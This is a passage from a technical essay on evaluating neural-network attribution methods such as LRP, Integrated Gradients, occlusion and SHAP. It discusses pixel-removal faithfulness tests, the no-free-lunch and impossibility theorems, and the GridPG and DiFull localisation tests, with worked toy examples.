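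Inpainting, which fills a gap from the surrounding pixels, avoids harsh edges. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses it in pixel flipping to limit the uncontrolled behaviour of classifiers on unrealistic images. But in their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues found that, even with inpainting, removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients lowered the output by far the fastest at first but then stalled. They attribute the early drop to adversarial examples, which did not arise with occlusion or LRP. Also, if the neighbouring pixels are enough for inpainting to restore a feature, removing that feature will have little effect even if the network relied on it.

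These choices can reverse a comparison. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) scored three methods on handwritten digits, once by replacing pixels with uniform noise and once by blurring them. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

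Switching from one replacement to the other moves LRP from last place to first. Both replacements are common, and the test gives no basis for choosing between the two rankings. Tuning LRP with one replacement could easily lead to different rules than tuning it with the other.

### What the score leaves out

Even if the effects are good evidence, a score reflects only some of them. Removing one segment at a time misses interactions between segments, and these make a measurable difference. Pihlgren and Främling scored their sampled-mask explanations by removing pixels in two orders, least important first and most important first, and subtracting the average output for the second order from the average for the first. Explanations based on removing one segment at a time scored 13.3%. Those based on removing random groups of segments scored between 24.0% and 25.8%, but took 4,000 or 8,000 forward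 passes instead of about 50.

With only 50 random groups, the result depended on how the method turned outputs into scores. Simple averages reached 16.0%, while LIME and SHAP, which fit a linear model, fell to 6.8%. An image had up to 49 segments, so the linear model had about as many unknowns as measurements. Removing segments together provides information that removing them one at a time does not, but extracting it takes many joint removals.

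Pihlgren and Främling report that scores from a single removal order rank explanations inconsistently when the replacement for removed pixels changes from, say, a random colour to inpainting. Subtracting one order's score from the other's gives a more reliable ranking because both orders produce strange images, and part of that shared effect cancels out.

Wickstrøm and colleagues list four choices behind a typical faithfulness score: how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, how to reduce the resulting curve to one number, and how to normalise the attribution. The same attribution can therefore score well on one version and badly on another, as LRP-0 does on the neuron's pairs under correlation and infidelity.

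*Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) combines faithfulness, robustness and localisation into one score. This makes methods easier to rank, but whoever designs the score still decides how much each property counts.

### Testing an explanation on its own target

A method tuned on a test will do well on that test. For example, occlusion gets a perfect infidelity score on single removals because its attributions are the effects of those removals, so the score gives us no new information about the network.

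Methods can benefit in this way without any tuning. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explained a small neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 test points, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and checked how little the output changed. When they set these features to zero, occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The first group compares the input with zero or scales it towards zero. The second describes small changes around the input, and SmoothGrad itself uses Gaussian noise. Each group did best on the test that most resembled its own perturbations. An active search can exploit a test much further, as I-GOS did with artificial masks when run without its roughness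 penalty.

A score can also improve without any change to the explanation. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe how a researcher could hold the attribution maps fixed and search the accepted test settings for the one that most favours a chosen method $m$:

$$\max_{a \in A} \; F(e_m, a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}, a) .$$

Here $F$ is the evaluation score (higher is better), $e_m$ is the attribution map from method $m$, and $A$ contains the settings that other researchers would find reasonable. Searching $A$ for settings that raise $F$ leaves the explanation unchanged, whereas tuning LRP raises $F$ on a fixed test by changing the explanation. To guard against settings chosen to favor one method, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under many settings and averaging the ranks. A tuned hybrid could use this average rank as its objective.

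The usual response to the circularity objection is to test on perturbations that the search did not use. Han and colleagues recommend splitting perturbations into training, validation and test sets, as in ordinary machine learning, and note that implementations of LIME generally don't. Decker and colleagues evaluated their fitted weights on fresh perturbations, and the improvement remained.

Testing on held-out removals rules out the possibility that a method scored well only by memorising a few removals, but it does not show that this type of removal is the right test. If the baseline is 1 for every feature, occlusion gives the neuron's $x_2$ a score of 0, and every held-out removal will be consistent with that score. Changing the baseline to 0 shows that $x_2$ can matter.

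Transfer to a new baseline is therefore stronger evidence than transfer to new draws from the old one, and transfer to a different kind of metric is stronger still. The weights that Decker and colleagues fitted to infidelity transferred to a new baseline but not to ROAD, a different metric. Even success on both would not test whether replacing pixels and recording the output is a good way to measure faithfulness, because infidelity and ROAD both rely on it.

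### The no-free-lunch theorem

Could a better search find an explanation that agrees with every perturbation? Han and colleagues prove that it usually can't. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that approximates the network $f$ over some neighbourhood, which is a distribution of altered inputs. For a list of scores, $g$ is linear. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of permitted simple models and $\ell$ a loss that is zero only where $f$ and $g$ agree. The distance between the network and this set is the worst-case loss of its best member:

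$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x) .$$

According to the theorem, however small the loss of an explanation $g^{*}$ is on its own neighbourhood, its largest loss on some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof is that even the best member of $\mathcal{G}$ has a loss of $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ at its worst input, so $g^{*}$ must have a loss at least that large at some input, and therefore on any neighbourhood containing that input.

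For the three-input neuron with a zero baseline, the distance is easy to calculate if the loss is the absolute error in the predicted effect. A good fit needs the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to sum to about 1, the score of $x_3$ to be about −2, and all three scores to sum to about 1. The first two requirements give a total of about −1, which is 2 less than the third requires. The best compromise misses each requirement by 2/3, for example with the scores (1, 0.67, −1.33). Occlusion makes no error on single removals, so by the theorem it must be wrong by at least 2/3 on some larger removal. It is wrong by 1 on three of them.

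The theorem makes no assumption about the form of the loss, the simple models or the first neighbourhood. But it is informative only if $f$ is not in $\mathcal{G}$. Otherwise, the distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere, as for the linear neuron $g$.

It may also matter little in practice, because the second neighbourhood can be one that no user cares about. Han and colleagues stress that once someone specifies the neighbourhood, a best explanation for it exists. This supports tuning on perturbation tests if the engineer chooses the perturbations because they matter for the intended use, not because they are convenient.

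### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user can infer from an attribution about a model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score a little would raise or lower the predicted chance of a loan. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness here is relative to the average output over a distribution of baselines, which may be a single point. Linearity means that whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

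Now take any two behaviours that the model might have as feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its value, such as rising and falling. A test looks at the attribution and guesses which behaviour the model has. Its specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem says that every such test satisfies

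$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity} .$$

A coin flip that ignores the attribution already achieves equality.

The theorem assumes that the baseline has some probability of lying outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size.

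Three functions of one feature show how the proof works. The input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0, so completeness alone means the score must be $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(4x,\, 3 - 2x)$ | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| $\max(x,\, 3 - 5x)$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The first two functions have the same score, but a small increase in $x$ raises one and lowers the other. The first and third are identical near the input, but their scores have opposite signs. Changing the function's shape between the baseline and the input can produce any score without affecting the behaviour the user asks about.

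This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing, although the features were single pixels, which people rarely interpret one by one.

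The gradient does better on small changes because it has no distant baseline, but this also limits what it can tell us about other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any polynomial, its gradient at one input gives no information about its values at other inputs, because some polynomial matches that gradient and any chosen values elsewhere. The gradient is informative if the possible models have smooth and bounded gradients.

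#### Which hybrids the theorems cover

Bilodeau and colleagues name Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and their definition of Integrated Gradients averages over a distribution of baselines, so it includes expected gradients. Their result also covers the guided and spectral versions. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, integrating the gradient along any path from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$ gives feature $j$ the score $f_j(x_j) - f_j(b_j)$, so every path method is both complete and linear in this sense.

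| Hybrid | No-free-lunch theorem | Impossibility theorem |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No, not complete |
| Integrated Gradients and its variants | Yes | Yes |
| Optimised masks | No, a mask does not predict other effects | No, not complete |
| LRP tuned by perturbation tests | Yes, if the scores predict removals | Not in general, since biases take relevance |
| Maps with fitted weights | Yes, if the scores predict removals | Not in general, since normalisation breaks completeness |
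| Attribution patching and RelP | Yes, for joint patches | No, not complete |

A method can fall outside the impossibility theorem and still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues say that optimised masks, including I-GOS and iGOS++, often work better in practice, but that there is still no theory of when they can be trusted.

Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both. The paper's own theorem concerns rankings of strongly correlated features. If equally good models can rank such features in opposite orders, no single ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. Models can disagree this way because they can fit the same data using different inputs, as the neurons $f$ and $h$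 do. This result limits what we can learn about the data by explaining one network, but we can still explain that network.

The impossibility theorem is a reason not to treat perturbation scores as a general measure of quality. An attribution can predict the effect of replacing features with a distant baseline and still be useless for judging a small change. If the user can state the question precisely, perturbations can answer it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten watermark pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 forward passes on random small changes are enough to find, with over 90% probability, whether altering the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of passes needed grows exponentially with the number of features, which is one reason to use attributions despite their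 limits.

### Tests that do not remove features

If removal tests share an assumption, other evidence has to come from tests that don't make it.

Weight randomisation checks whether an attribution map depends on what the network has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, barely did. Leon Sixt and colleagues reported in 2020 that maps from several LRP rules hardly depended on the weights of the later layers. Occlusion needs no such check, because its scores are differences between the network's outputs.

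The neuron shows how a propagation rule can miss a change in the weights. If the weight of $x_3$ goes from −1 to −0.5, the output rises from 1 to 2 and the occlusion scores go from (1, 1, −2) to (2, 1, −1). LRP-αβ with α = 1 gives (0.67, 0.33, 0) before the change and (1.33, 0.67, 0) after it, and the two heatmaps are identical once each is rescaled to the same range. Passing a test of sensitivity to the weights is little evidence that a map is faithful, since arbitrary numbers computed from the weights would pass too.

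CLEVR-XAI tests explanations without removing pixels. It uses computer-generated scenes of simple shapes with questions about them, such as the colour of a particular cylinder. The program that writes each question records which objects determine the answer, so evaluators can measure how much relevance falls on them. These are the objects that correct reasoning needs, but a network may reach the right answer by a shortcut, and a map that faithfully shows the shortcut would then score badly.

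The Grid Pointing Game (GridPG) has a similar weakness. It arranges four confidently classified images of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, explains the score of one class, and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on that class's image. An even spread scores 0.25. But if two of the images show dogs of different breeds, the network may use features of one as evidence for the other, and a faithful explanation would then score lower.

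**DiFull**, first proposed in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removes this doubt by changing the network. It passes each of the four images through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier. When one image is explained, the other three have no connection to the output, so any attribution they receive is certainly wrong. One of the three belongs to the same class as the explained image, so the test also detects methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

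Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, ran both grid tests on seven image classifiers, with 2,000 attributions per method and test. These are the results for maps of the input pixels, except for Grad-CAM, which works on the last convolutional layer:

| Method | GridPG | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Poor | Near-perfect |
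| LRP, α = 1 in most convolutional layers | Strong | Near-perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Strong | Highlights both images of the class |
| Occlusion | Moderate | Near-perfect |
| RISE | Poor | Good on about half the images |

The gradient methods pass DiFull almost automatically because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion passes because covering a disconnected pixel does not change the output. RISE fails because its random masks cover connected and disconnected regions together, so both receive credit for the result. Using perturbations therefore does not guarantee a faithful map.

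LRP's strong GridPG result depends on the value of γ used in the convolutional layers. LRP localised poorly with γ up to 0.01 and well with larger values. Rao and colleagues suggest that a large γ improves localisation by suppressing negative contributions, so that the map keeps the signs it had near the output. If so, LRP localises well partly because it leaves out some of what the network computes.

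Rao and colleagues call DiFull a coarse sanity check, since it can't show whether the attribution within the connected image is correct. Even its guarantee for LRP can fail. They added a layer in which two neurons collect the activity of the disconnected images and cancel each other out. The output stayed the same, but LRP-αβ with α = 1 moved nearly all the relevance to images that could not affect the output.

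#### A better score and a worse explanation

Applying the same construction to the three-input neuron directly tests the three-step argument. The construction adds a fourth input, $x_4 = 6$, that feeds two extra neurons. Both pass on its value, one with a weight of +1 and the other with −1, so $x_4$ cannot affect the output. The table compares three LRP attributions by their summed squared errors over the four single removals.

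| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.03 | 1.62 | 0.81 | −1.57 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.67 | 5.84 |

The perturbation test is useful here for ruling out LRP-αβ, which gives two thirds of the relevance to an input that has no effect. But among the LRP-γ rules, the best score comes from a γ of about 0.03, which has a much lower error than LRP-0 and yet gives $x_4$ a score of 0.14. This γ scores best because the small error it adds on $x_4$ is outweighed by a larger improvement on $x_1$. Despite its better perturbation score, the tuned rule fails the DiFull test, which LRP-0 passes.

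It is unknown how often this happens in real networks. The study by Rao and colleagues includes Integrated Gradients and a small comparison with SmoothGrad, so DiFull has been used to test some hybrids that average gradients. The study does not include optimised masks, LRP rules chosen by perturbation tests or maps with fitted weights. Testing these with DiFull would be straightforward, since it needs no more computation than GridPG.
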